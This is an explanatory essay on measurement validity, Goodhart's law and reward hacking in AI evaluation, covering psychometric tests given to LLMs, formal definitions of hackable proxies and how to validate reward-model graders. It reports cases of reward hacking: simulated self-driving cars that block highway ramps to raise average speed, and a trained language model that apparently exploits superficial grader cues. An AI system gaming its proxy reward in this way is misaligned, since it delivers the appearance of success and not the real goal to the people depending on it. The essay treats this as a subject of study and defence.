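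A proxy can track the goal within every group and still mislead anyone who compares the groups. Comparing them requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of an attribute have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, take the formal definition from the psychometrician William Meredith:

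F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here F is the distribution of the score X, ξ is the attribute and g is the group. They model the answer to a single question as

answer = α + λ × ξ + noise

where α is a baseline and λ, the loading, is how strongly the answer depends on the attribute. If α differs between groups, scores can still rank people within each group, but people with the same attribute get different scores. Medical costs had this defect as a measure of health needs, because Black patients cost less than White patients with equal needs. If λ differs, the same change in the attribute moves the score by different amounts, and if λ is zero in one group, the answer doesn't depend on the attribute there at all.

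Researchers often give AI systems questionnaires that psychologists developed for people. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models answer them the way people do. Personality questionnaires include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted", and scoring reverses the answers to one of each pair. A person who agrees with one statement usually disagrees with the other. They measured the tendency to agree with everything on a scale where consistent answers give 0 and constant strong agreement gives 4. The average over about a million people was close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5. GPT-4's score was higher than 89 percent of people's but still within the range of human variation. The other two scores were well outside that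 range.

Total scores can hide this. On a five-point questionnaire where half the statements are worded in the opposite direction, a program that always gives the same answer averages exactly 3. Sühr and colleagues cite a human sample whose averages for the five main personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. A researcher who compares only the averages might therefore conclude that the program has a typical human personality.

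In a second experiment, the 2023 study had each model answer a 60-item questionnaire while playing 100 different characters. Human answers to this questionnaire fall into five clusters, one for each trait, but no model's answers did. This is good evidence that the questionnaire does not work the same way for these models, but weaker evidence about whether they have anything like a personality. The variation came from characters the researchers assigned, because the models' answers hardly varied without such prompting. The models are also at least three generations out of date.

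Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for humans. The scores did not match the models' behavior in realistic tasks, and some correlated negatively with it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which rephrasing the prompt could give the same model nearly the opposite profile. A questionnaire that is valid for the adults it was designed for can therefore be invalid for AI systems from its first use, even if no developer has tried to raise the score.

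Sühr and colleagues extend the argument to intelligence tests and school exams, where it seems weaker. A system that solves the algebra problems on an exam can solve those problems, whatever method it uses. As with the Mathematical Olympiad problems, the doubtful step is inferring a wider ability from the score.

### Hackability and the set of policies

In reinforcement learning, definitions of proxy failure state the cases explicitly. A policy is a rule for what a system does in each situation, and J(π) is the total reward it can expect from following policy π. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

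J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ improves the proxy and makes the true result worse. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning it scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2, so the rewards are hackable. But if the battery lasts for only one room, no available policy is worth more than cleaning the attic, and the same two rewards are unhackable.

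A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but it becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic with probability one half has an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and an expected true value of 0.5, while always cleaning the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true value of 1, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that, roughly, if a set of policies contains some policy along with every small random variation on it, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant. They also present a theorem that for any finite set of policies, some proxy is unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem by adding a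 condition that rules out sets in which the policies' patterns of behavior all lie along a single line.

Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict, since one badly ranked pair makes a proxy hackable even though training may never come across that pair. Nor does the definition distinguish a proxy that stopped working from one that never worked. For example, the exact negative of the goal counts as hackable, although it never helped. The definition also counts a constant reward, which carries no information, as unhackable.

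### Correlation under a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, add the missing starting point, a base policy such as ordinary human driving. They require the proxy to have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does. Optimizing the negative of the goal also does harm, but they do not count this as reward hacking because the reward was not a good proxy "in the first place". The definition therefore excludes proxies that are already invalid under the base policy.

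One of their tests uses a simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is to reduce everyone's commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. After training on speed alone, the self-driving cars blocked the ramps onto the highway. Traffic already on the highway moved freely, but those on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward, the negative of total commuting time, fell from about −2,300 to −57,400.

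Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly things can go while the system's behavior stays close to the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. D measures how much the system's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's, and it grows quickly when the system often does things that the base policy rarely does. Suppose r is 0.6 and the proxy rises by 1. If D is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.33. If D is 4, the formula allows it to fall by as much as 1. The proxy gain cannot exceed √D, so as r approaches zero the formula stops guaranteeing any improvement, however close the developer keeps the system to the base policy.

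Penalizing large values of D raised the true reward in the traffic simulator to about −1,150, roughly twice as good as the base policy. This result is somewhat optimistic because it uses the penalty strength that worked best on the true reward, which a developer normally cannot see.

The requirement that r be positive is easy to meet. Graphology would meet it with a correlation of 0.02, and so would the jargon quiz in a mixed pool of apprentices and qualified welders. The definition excludes proxies that were useless on the reference distribution, but it admits those that correlated with the goal only because of which people or cases the distribution included.

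### Is extremal Goodhart only invalidity outside the checked range?

In the extremal type of Goodhart failure, selection pushes cases into a region where the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. If validity always refers to a set of cases, the proxy could simply have been invalid all along outside the range anyone had checked. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit has had that flaw since it was made. Manheim and Garrabrant say that a form of the extremal type occurs in statistics as "out of sample prediction".

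A reader's comment on the online essay *All I know is Goodhart* gives an example that fits this view. Someone's true utility is x + 2y, but in their experience y has always been 10, while x has varied between 1 and 4. They adopt x as their proxy, and so far it has correlated perfectly with utility. However, x and y draw on the same resources and cannot add up to more than 20. Raising x from 2 to 10 increases utility from 22 to 30. After that, each extra unit of x reduces y by one, and utility falls to 20 when x reaches 20. The formula for utility never changed. The proxy was always going to fail above x = 10, and data from the old range could not have revealed this.

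The deflationary claim is therefore correct as a description of the proxy, but the same reasoning applies to every other type of Goodhart failure. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the goal and the proxy have fixed values in every possible state of the world. By this reasoning, applicants coached to memorize eight motor faults are simply people the employer had not tested before, and the test was always invalid for them. If this counts as initial invalidity, the term no longer distinguishes a repair test that worked for years from handwriting analysis, which never worked.

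More seriously, the claim leaves out how the new cases were chosen. Suppose that in 9,990 of 10,000 cases the proxy equals the goal, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In the other ten, the proxy is 10 and the goal is −10. The overall correlation is still about 0.82. A check of 500 random cases would miss all ten bad ones about 60 percent of the time, and anyone who kept using random cases would rarely meet one. But anyone who chose the ten cases with the highest proxy values would get all ten bad ones.

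Optimization favors cases in which the proxy is too high, so how often they turn up depends on the amount of optimization pressure as well as on how common they are. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a highway ramp, so even a very large record of their driving would contain few examples. Training produced this behavior because it raised average speed. Ordinary prediction outside the sample has no bias toward cases in which the proxy is too high. A scout who moves to another country meets unfamiliar players, but nobody has picked them because height overstates their ability.

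Calling both failures invalidity also hides a practical difference. Limiting optimization, as in the traffic simulator, can help only if the proxy worked on the reference distribution.

Anyone who accepts the deflationary claim therefore still needs to know how hard they will optimize before they can decide which cases to check. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of ten candidates is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest-scoring of a million is about 4.9. The highest score in a random sample of 1,000 cases is typically only about 3.2, so the sample could support choosing the best of ten but would probably contain no case scoring close to the best of a million.

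## Whether the effects of using a measure bear on its validity

Once people know that a score matters, they may respond in ways that nobody could have checked beforehand. Using the score can also help or harm them, such as by getting them into a course or keeping them out of a job. Measurement theorists disagree about whether such effects bear on validity. If they do, many Goodhart failures are cases in which the measure was invalid from the start.

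### Messick's table

Much of the dispute concerns a table that Messick published in a 1989 handbook chapter. He had already described its four cells in words in *Evidence and Ethics in the Evaluation of Tests* (1981). The table crosses two functions of a test, interpreting scores and using them, with two ways to justify it, by evidence and by consequences. In 1995, Messick gave this version:

| | Interpreting the score | Using the score |
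|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Construct validity | Construct validity, plus relevance to the purpose and usefulness in the setting |
| **Consequences** | Construct validity, plus the value implications of the interpretation | All of the above, plus the social consequences of the use |

Suppose a school sorts pupils by an intelligence test. The top row covers whether the scores reflect intelligence and whether they help the school make this decision at a reasonable cost. The bottom left cell covers what the label implies, since a low score for "intelligence" sounds like a judgment of the child in a way that a low score for vocabulary and puzzles does not. The bottom right cell covers what happens to the pupils. Messick admits that the cells overlap, because consequences are a kind of evidence and interpreting a score is one way of using it.

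Messick holds that bad effects count against validity only when they come from a flaw in the measure, such as one of his two threats (leaving out part of the construct, or picking up something irrelevant). The table therefore does not imply that any test that does harm is invalid. If an accurate test leads to harm, he calls that a problem of social policy. He also rejects "consequential validity" as a separate type of validity.

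Good effects don't make a flawed score valid either. Messick discusses employers and agencies that adjust test scores by group to help minority applicants. He writes that these adjustments distort what the scores mean, whatever the social benefits, and that psychologists should keep them separate from valid measurement.

On this narrower claim, harm is mostly a clue to where researchers should look for a flaw, and it is the flaw that makes the interpretation invalid.

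### The two sides

In 1997, four measurement specialists debated whether a test's consequences bear on its validity in a single issue of the journal *Educational Measurement: Issues and Practice*. Lorrie Shepard and Robert Linn wanted to keep consequences within validity. They argued that a score is always validated for some use. A school tests pupils because it expects some good to come from using the results, so what actually happens is evidence about whether that expectation was right. Linn also worried that if consequences were not part of validity, testing organizations would give them less priority.

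James Popham and William Mehrens agreed that somebody should study consequences but objected to calling this validity. A test result that correctly shows a pupil can't divide fractions is still correct if the teacher responds by making the pupil repeat the year. Mehrens distinguished the accuracy of an inference about a person from the success of the treatment that follows, much as a doctor can make the right diagnosis and prescribe the wrong drug.

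Gregory Cizek later argued that Messick's definition contradicts itself, because it requires one overall judgment of what the scores mean and whether their use is justified, and the two don't combine. A test's use can do harm without making its scores less accurate, and that accuracy doesn't excuse the harm. Cizek proposes that researchers validate the meaning of the scores and justify their use in separate inquiries. Borsboom and colleagues also leave social consequences out of validity, since on their causal account it depends only on whether the attribute exists and affects the scores.

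The two sides would ask for many of the same studies. They disagree about who must study a test's consequences, and about what its publisher may claim before anyone has done so.

### Larry P. v. Riles

A court case from California shows what each position implies. In 1971, the families of Black children in San Francisco sued over their placement in classes for pupils whom the state then called "educable mentally retarded". These classes covered little of the regular curriculum, and schools relied heavily on IQ tests to fill them. In the late 1970s, Black children made up about 10 percent of the state's pupils but about 25 percent of those in the classes. In *Larry P. v. Riles* (1979), federal judge Robert Peckham barred schools from using IQ tests to place Black children in these classes, and an appeals court upheld the ban in 1984.

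Peckham didn't think the state could defend the tests just by showing that IQ scores predict performance in school. He reasoned that a school can't deny children the chance to improve just because a test suggests they will be poor students. The state had to show that the tests picked out children who belonged in these particular classes, and he found that it had not.

Suppose the tests underestimated Black children because some questions assumed experiences more common in White homes. Everyone in the dispute would then call the interpretation invalid for these children. The high share of Black pupils in the classes would have been a reason to look for the flaw.

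Suppose instead that the scores were accurate about what each child could do at the time, and that the gap came from poverty and worse schools. Popham and Mehrens would say that the scores were valid but the state used them badly. Under Messick's narrower claim, this would also be a matter of social policy. Shepard and Linn would answer that the state was also claiming that low scorers belonged in separate classes, so evidence about what children learned there bears directly on that claim.

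An IQ test can predict pupils' progress perfectly and still not help decide whether to place them in a regular or a special class. Suppose pupils gain one month of reading age per year for every 10 points of IQ in regular classes, and half that in special classes. A pupil with an IQ of 60 would gain six months in a regular class and three in a special one. The score predicts progress exactly in both settings, but moving any pupil to the special class halves that pupil's progress. Placement by IQ helps only if low scorers learn more in the special class than they would in the regular one.

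Whether they do is a question of fact, so the complaint that Shepard and Linn mix measurement with ethics is weaker than it first appears, at least for this kind of consequence. The ethical questions come after that, such as whether a small gain in reading would justify separating children from their classmates. The critics can accept all this and still say the example concerns the placement policy, not the meaning of an IQ score.

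In *PASE v. Hannon* (1980), a federal judge in Chicago ruled the opposite way from Peckham. He read the test questions himself, thought few were biased, and let schools keep using the tests as part of a wider assessment. His review addressed whether the scores were accurate, but it did not show that the children learned more in special classes.

Shepard analyzed special-education placement in *Evaluating Test Validity*. Messick thought her analysis neglected a step. Schools combined information about pupils' thinking, health, behavior and schoolwork, so in his view they also needed a justified rule for using it to decide placement.

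### The wording of the Standards

The main professional guidance in the United States is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The National Council on Measurement in Education has published it jointly with two other associations since 1966, according to the council's page *Testing Standards*. The current edition, from 2014, makes use part of the definition of validity, which is the degree to which evidence and theory support "interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests".

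The 2014 edition follows Messick's narrower claim about consequences. Evidence about them is relevant to validity only "when it can be traced to a source of invalidity". One of its examples is a demanding reading test for a job that needs only basic literacy. If the test lowers one group's hiring rate, the harm comes from a flaw in the test. In another, a personality test predicts an aspect of job performance, but some applicants resent it as an invasion of privacy. An employer might reasonably drop the test for that reason, even though the prediction is still valid.

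A third example fits less well. A school district screens children for kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. If the district claims only that high scorers do better at kindergarten tasks, evidence that the scores predict this is enough. If it claims that screening gives children the greatest benefit, the 2014 edition says that interpreting the scores as a sign of readiness might not be valid, because low scorers may gain more from attending. Here the effect of a decision counts against an interpretation, even if the test left nothing out and measured nothing irrelevant. That is close to Shepard's position. The example also supports Cizek's complaint that the *Standards* confuse what scores mean with how people use them. However, the *Standards* make the developer responsible for showing that the scores measure readiness skills and the district responsible for evaluating its admissions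 policy.

A revision of the *Standards* is under way. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the committee writing it, and NCME's *President's Message* (2026) said in June that the revision was on track for public comment in early fall. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues (2025) report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that some NCME members wanted more emphasis on evidence about consequences. The survey had only 69 usable responses from about 1,700 invitations, so it is little evidence of what most members want or what the committee will do.

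### When a test collapses under high stakes

Goodhart's law concerns effects on scores, whereas Popham and Mehrens mainly argued about effects on people. The two kinds of effect don't always occur together. Special classes can harm children while their IQ scores stay accurate, and coaching can make the repair test useless while harming only the employer. The critics can also agree that coached scores are misleading, because that concerns what the scores measure.

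The two views still differ on when the repair test went wrong. Someone who validates scores for a use has to defend a claim such as "This test will identify good mechanics among applicants who know that a job depends on it." If coaching wipes out the correlation, and would do so whenever a job was at stake, that claim was false from the start. The 0.33 in the published studies came almost entirely from people who already had the job, so it was evidence for a different claim. In that case, the test was never valid for high-stakes hiring, and what seemed to be a Goodhart failure was initial invalidity.

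If the effects of using a measure bear on its validity, even Goodhart's own example would count as a measure that was never valid, rather than a valid one that failed. The money supply was a good guide to incomes and inflation while central banks only watched it. But if it was bound to fail once they tried to use it for control, it was never valid for that purpose.

If validity does not depend on the effects of use, the repair test measured skill until applicants memorized the eight motors, and then it stopped. In the following comparison, the correlations with a job at stake are invented:

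| Measure | Correlation with nothing at stake | Correlation with a job at stake | If effects of use count | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 0.02 | 0.02 | Never valid for hiring | Invalid from the start |
| Repair test, same eight motors | 0.33 | 0.05 | Never valid for hiring | Goodhart failure |
| Repair test, new motors each time | 0.33 | 0.30 | Valid for hiring | No failure |

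The use-based view classes both handwriting analysis and the eight-motor test as invalid, although the employer should abandon the first and could repair the second by changing the motors. Reclassifying extremal failures as invalidity outside the checked range has the same drawback. But the other view has a drawback too, since a publisher could truthfully call the eight-motor test valid without telling employers that it stops working once applicants are coached.

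The 2014 *Standards* partly deal with this without settling the theory. They ask researchers to point out how the conditions of a validity study differ from normal testing, such as in test takers' motivation and preparation. They also ask publishers who claim that coaching makes little difference to document how much scores change with coaching.

Calling a test "never valid" also makes little sense if it took years to fail. Suppose the eight-motor test picked good mechanics for ten years before the first training firm opened. It was valid for hiring during those years, with real jobs at stake, so on a sensible use-based view, validity depends on the period as well as the use. A test can then lose validity for the same use, and that loss is again a Goodhart failure. The only cases still in dispute are tests that would fail as soon as anything depended on them.

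### The same dispute about AI measurement

Writers on AI have mostly counted consequences as part of validity. *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, brought the vocabulary of measurement theory to research on algorithmic fairness and lists consequential validity as one of seven aspects of construct validity. Messick insisted in *Validity* (1987) that there is only one type of validity. Salaudeen and colleagues depart further from him than Jacobs and Wallach do, treating consequential validity as one of five forms, alongside construct validity instead of within it. They acknowledge that Borsboom and colleagues disagree with this wider view of validity.

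Their example is the use of Mathematical Olympiad problems to evaluate AI systems. They ask whether emphasizing these problems narrows research and leads people to overlook other reasoning skills. By Messick's narrower claim, these effects wouldn't count against a statement that a system is good at Olympiad problems, which could be true whatever happens to research. They would be relevant to a statement about reasoning in general, because the neglected skills are also missing from the test.

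Salaudeen and colleagues also discuss the European Union's AI Act, which refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk and so carry extra obligations. If a benchmark doesn't capture the risk, regulators may feel safe when they shouldn't. Both sides can call that invalidity, since the harm comes from a flaw in the measure. They would disagree about a benchmark that captured the risk well at first but stopped doing so once developers trained their models to score lower on it to avoid the obligations.

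Dell and Rambachan (2026) discuss this second kind of case in *Construct Validity*, a set of lecture slides for economists. They call construct validity "use-contingent" and warn that a measure that works when researchers use it only for description can lose its validity once people base decisions on it and others adjust their behavior in response. They describe this as a version of Goodhart's law for the definition of constructs, and they expect AI to make it worse because some measures are now cheap enough to deploy in real time and at scale. Their wording implies that a measure that fails in this way was valid at first.

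The slides also turn Cronbach and Meehl's network of predictions into a set of inequalities. A candidate measure m is admissible if it meets conditions such as

Corr(m, Z) ≥ c and |Corr(m, W)| ≤ d

where Z is something the construct should go with, W is something it should be distinct from, and the researcher chooses the limits c and d. The amount by which a measure passes or fails a condition is its slack. Researchers then report the range of results that all the admissible measures give, instead of the result from one favored measure.

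Calculating the slack before and after people start to act on a measure would distinguish the two failures, although the slides don't do this. Suppose a language model reads companies' annual reports and scores how much they invest in training their workers. Let Z be spending on training according to payroll records, and let c be 0.4. If the correlation is 0.5 at first, the slack is +0.1. Investors then start rewarding high scores, companies rewrite their reports, and the correlation drops to 0.25, so the slack falls to −0.15. A measure that never tracked training, with a correlation of 0.1 in both periods, would have a slack of −0.3 each time.

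The comparison works only if the payroll records stay accurate. Dell and Rambachan recommend including some well-accepted measures constructed by a different method, but a different method offers little protection if investors also start to reward reported training expenses. Companies could then relabel ordinary meetings as training, and the two measures might still agree after both had stopped tracking the goal.

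## Testing a proxy before optimizing against it

A proxy that never tracked its goal is flawed before anyone optimizes against it, so a test beforehand can reveal the flaw. Suppose a company runs a chatbot for chemistry students. The chatbot drafts 16 answers to each question, and a second language model, the grader, scores each draft from 0 to 100 for correctness. The company wants to show students the highest-scoring draft, and it may later train the chatbot on the scores.

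### The goal and the rival explanations

The company first has to decide what it means by "correct" and what it will do with the scores. An answer could count as correct if the final result is right, or only if every step that a student might copy is right. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend writing out the claim and asking whether it concerns something observable, such as agreement with a textbook, or a construct, such as chemical understanding. To help choose among 16 drafts, the grader must give higher scores to better answers to the *same* question. A grader that gave high scores to all answers to easy questions would also tend to score correct answers higher, since easy questions are more often answered correctly, but it wouldn't help the company choose a draft.

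Next, the company lists other things that could produce a high score, such as length, a confident tone, neat formatting and agreement with a mistake in the student's question. Manheim recommends a similar exercise called pre-gaming, in which people imagine how they would raise a metric without serving its goal. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that makes the right choice for the wrong reason. A user says that a presentation went terribly, and the grader correctly picks a sympathetic reply over a clinical one, but the reason it gives is the sympathetic reply's bulleted list. A test that only counted right choices would not reveal the faulty reasoning.

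Checking these explanations one at a time can miss some of them. Oprea and Bâra found that features such as length had weak effects on their own but influenced the predicted preferences when combined.

### How many answers to mark

For the criterion, chemists could work through each answer without seeing the grader's score and mark it from 0 to 10. If they mark two randomly chosen drafts per question, the company can correlate the difference in the grader's scores with the difference in the chemists' marks, which removes the effect of some questions being easier than others.

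The drafts used to test a reward model should come from the language model it will train. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one reward model correctly ranked 76.2 percent of answer pairs from a public dataset like the one it had trained on. It correctly ranked only 58.7 percent of pairs written by the language model it was going to train, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

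The number of questions needed depends on the smallest correlation worth finding, ρ:

n ≈ ((zα + zβ) / artanh ρ)² + 3

The function artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, converts a correlation to a scale on which its sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the correlation is. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, zα is 1.96. For 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of size ρ, zβ is 0.84. With these values, the company needs about 194 questions to detect a correlation of 0.2, 85 for 0.3 and 29 for 0.5. Detecting graphology's correlation of 0.02 would take about 19,600 applicants.

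Noisy marks increase the number of questions needed. If the marks have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.3 shows up as about 0.21, and the company needs 173 questions instead of 85.

A significant result rules out only a correlation of zero. If the company finds a correlation of 0.2 with 194 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.33. To test whether the correlation exceeds a useful minimum, such as 0.4, the company can replace artanh ρ in the formula with artanh ρ − artanh 0.4. If the true correlation is 0.6, this test needs about 111 questions.

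### Altered answers, subgroups and a small trial

The company can run an easy equivalent of the hidden-input tests that researchers used on inference benchmarks. It takes drafts that the chemists marked as correct, changes "exothermic" to "endothermic" or alters one digit of the result, and scores them again with everything else unchanged. If the scores barely fall, they mostly reflect something other than correctness.

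A test can also pair a good answer with the wrong question. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes such a test. The researchers altered users' prompts slightly, generated answers to the altered versions, and checked whether each grader could pick the one answer out of four that fitted the original prompt. The 21 leading graders they list scored between 80.5 and 98.4 percent. On another part of the benchmark, with instructions such as answering without the letter "u", the same graders scored only 35.0 to 66.3 percent. A grader can therefore recognize an off-topic answer and still miss a detail such as a wrong digit.

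The scores should also agree with measures that assess correctness in a different way, such as a program that recomputes the numbers. Among equally correct drafts, the scores should barely correlate with length or spelling. Malik and colleagues test something similar with questions that have several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A good grader scores "red" and "green" closer to each other than to a wrong answer.

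An overall score can hide large differences between topics. The grader with the highest average on RewardBench 2, 84.1 percent, scored 77.6 on mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro came fifth overall with 79.5 but had the best mathematics score of the leading graders, 89.8. A company whose students mostly ask for calculations might prefer it. Checking each topic separately takes more questions, however, because detecting a correlation of 0.3 requires 85 per topic, or 425 for five topics.

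Finally, the company can use the grader on a small scale and check whether the chemists' marks improve. For a new set of questions, the chemists mark the top-scoring draft and one random draft without knowing which is which. If scores and marks follow bell curves, the best of 16 drafts scores on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.3, its mark should then average about 0.53 standard deviations higher than a random draft's. Detecting this difference takes about 55 questions, fewer than the 85 needed to detect the correlation, because one draft in each pair has an extreme score. If the company plans to train the chatbot, it can also do a short training run and have the chemists mark answers from before and after.

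### How well accuracy predicts the trained system

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, the share of comparisons in which it scores the better answer higher. Several teams have tested whether this accuracy predicts how good a system optimized against the reward model will be.

A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 seems to predict well how good it is at selecting answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven tests, including ones on mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked.

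Benchmark scores were much less able to predict the results of training. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train a language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised this average to about 60.3, the level the same language model had reached by training directly on preference data. But results were much worse when the reward model was built from a different base model than the language model it trained, or had learned from a different set of prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models therefore led to little or no improvement.

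The contrast may come partly from the range of reward models compared, since the 113 varied widely in quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of training. A narrow range of quality can weaken a correlation, but it probably would not reverse one by itself. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the original benchmark. Malik and colleagues see a hint of this, because scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own. If so, the benchmark failed partly because of Goodhart's law.

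Most of these studies are too small to reliably detect a weak relationship. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained systems with 17 reward models. Accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60 percent of the variation in results, while accuracy on an older multilingual benchmark explained less than 10 percent, which was not statistically significant. By the sample-size formula, a study of 17 reward models has an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is at least 0.63. The older benchmark may therefore have some predictive value that the study could not detect.

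*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 with the results of selection and 0.37 with the results of training, both higher than those of two rival benchmarks. All of its rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if it ranked only six reward models. With six models, even a rank correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant.

Comparing individual reward models can still suggest what accuracy misses. Lai and colleagues trained the same language model with two reward models that write out their reasons and have similar accuracy on RewardBench 2 (87.9 and 88.5 percent). Reward rose steadily in both training runs, but with the second reward model, the language model's performance on other tests collapsed. When that reward model chose the right answer on RewardBench 2, its reasons failed to match a reference explanation 36.7 percent of the time,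 compared with 20.1 percent for the first. This is consistent with the language model learning to exploit superficial cues, but the two reward models also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better system. Training with its smallest reward model tended to make answers longer, while training with its largest kept their length much more stable. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations, which look for a reward model's weaknesses, predict training results better than average performance does.

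### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor teacher. Accuracy depends only on whether better answers get higher scores, and a grader that gave every wrong answer 70 and every right one 71 would be perfectly accurate. That is enough to choose the best of 16 drafts. Training, however, also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues call the spread of scores among the answers a system is likely to write the reward variance. They prove that the time training takes to improve the system by a given amount is at least proportional to

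(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model using six reward models. Five were trained on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from a public dataset. The sixth ranked every answer correctly but gave them nearly equal scores. Another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human preferences and defined the true reward. All the rewards were on the same overall scale. The table shows four of the six.

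| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the language model's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned only from the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, little separation | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, but at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation may not be typical, because there were only six reward models and one was designed to be accurate and slow. Accuracy also matters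 more in longer training. Razin and colleagues found that less accurate reward models could work better at first, but the true reward then leveled off sooner and sometimes fell.

A second experiment compared four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, on several language models. The reward model that worked best for training varied with the language model. The chemistry company should therefore test a grader with the chatbot it intends to train. It can measure the reward variance without chemists by scoring several drafts per question and checking how much the scores differ.

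Some errors in a reward can help training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove in a simplified setting that training can stall for a long time on mediocre answers if the system is already likely to write them. If the chatbot writes many half-right answers and few fully right ones, a grader that scores half-right answers as zero is a less valid measure of correctness, but the chatbot may learn faster with it. Errors on answers the chatbot almost never writes have little effect, at least early in training.

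Shang and colleagues used these results to design versions of accuracy that count errors according to how much harm they do. These versions usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but their correlation with those results was sometimes still weak. Together, these studies support using accuracy to choose a grader for selecting answers, but not relying on it to choose one for training.

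### Published checklists

Bean and colleagues turned their review of 445 benchmarks into a checklist for builders of new ones. It has 27 items under eight recommendations, several of which match steps in the chemistry example. Builders should define the ability they want to measure, control for unrelated skills, justify the sample size and check whether errors come from something other than the ability. They should also validate any program that extracts answers from a model's output. If the company's software misread some of the grader's scores, for instance, the grader would look worse than it is. Bean and colleagues want builders to publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain any item they skip.

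Salaudeen and colleagues write more for people who interpret existing results. They argue that no single checklist can settle validity, because the evidence a claim needs depends on how far it goes beyond the measurement. Even if a grader fails to measure chemical understanding, there could still be enough evidence for the narrower claim that it picks better drafts.

The two approaches are mostly compatible, but only Salaudeen and colleagues include predictive validity, which matters before optimization. Bean and colleagues ask builders to explain why a benchmark is relevant to real applications, but no item on their checklist requires checking scores against an outcome. The company could complete the checklist without finding out whether students get better answers.

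Evidence on whether people follow this advice is limited. The 445 benchmarks came out before the checklist, and nearly all had a weakness in at least one area. Only 35.2 percent included a comparison with another benchmark for a similar ability, and 32.4 percent included one with human performance. Neither paper measures whether practice has changed since, and there seems to be no published count of later benchmarks that follow either set of recommendations. RewardBench 2 meets several of the recommendations. About 70 percent of its prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, and its developers checked for overlap with 20 widely used tests.

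### What the checks can miss

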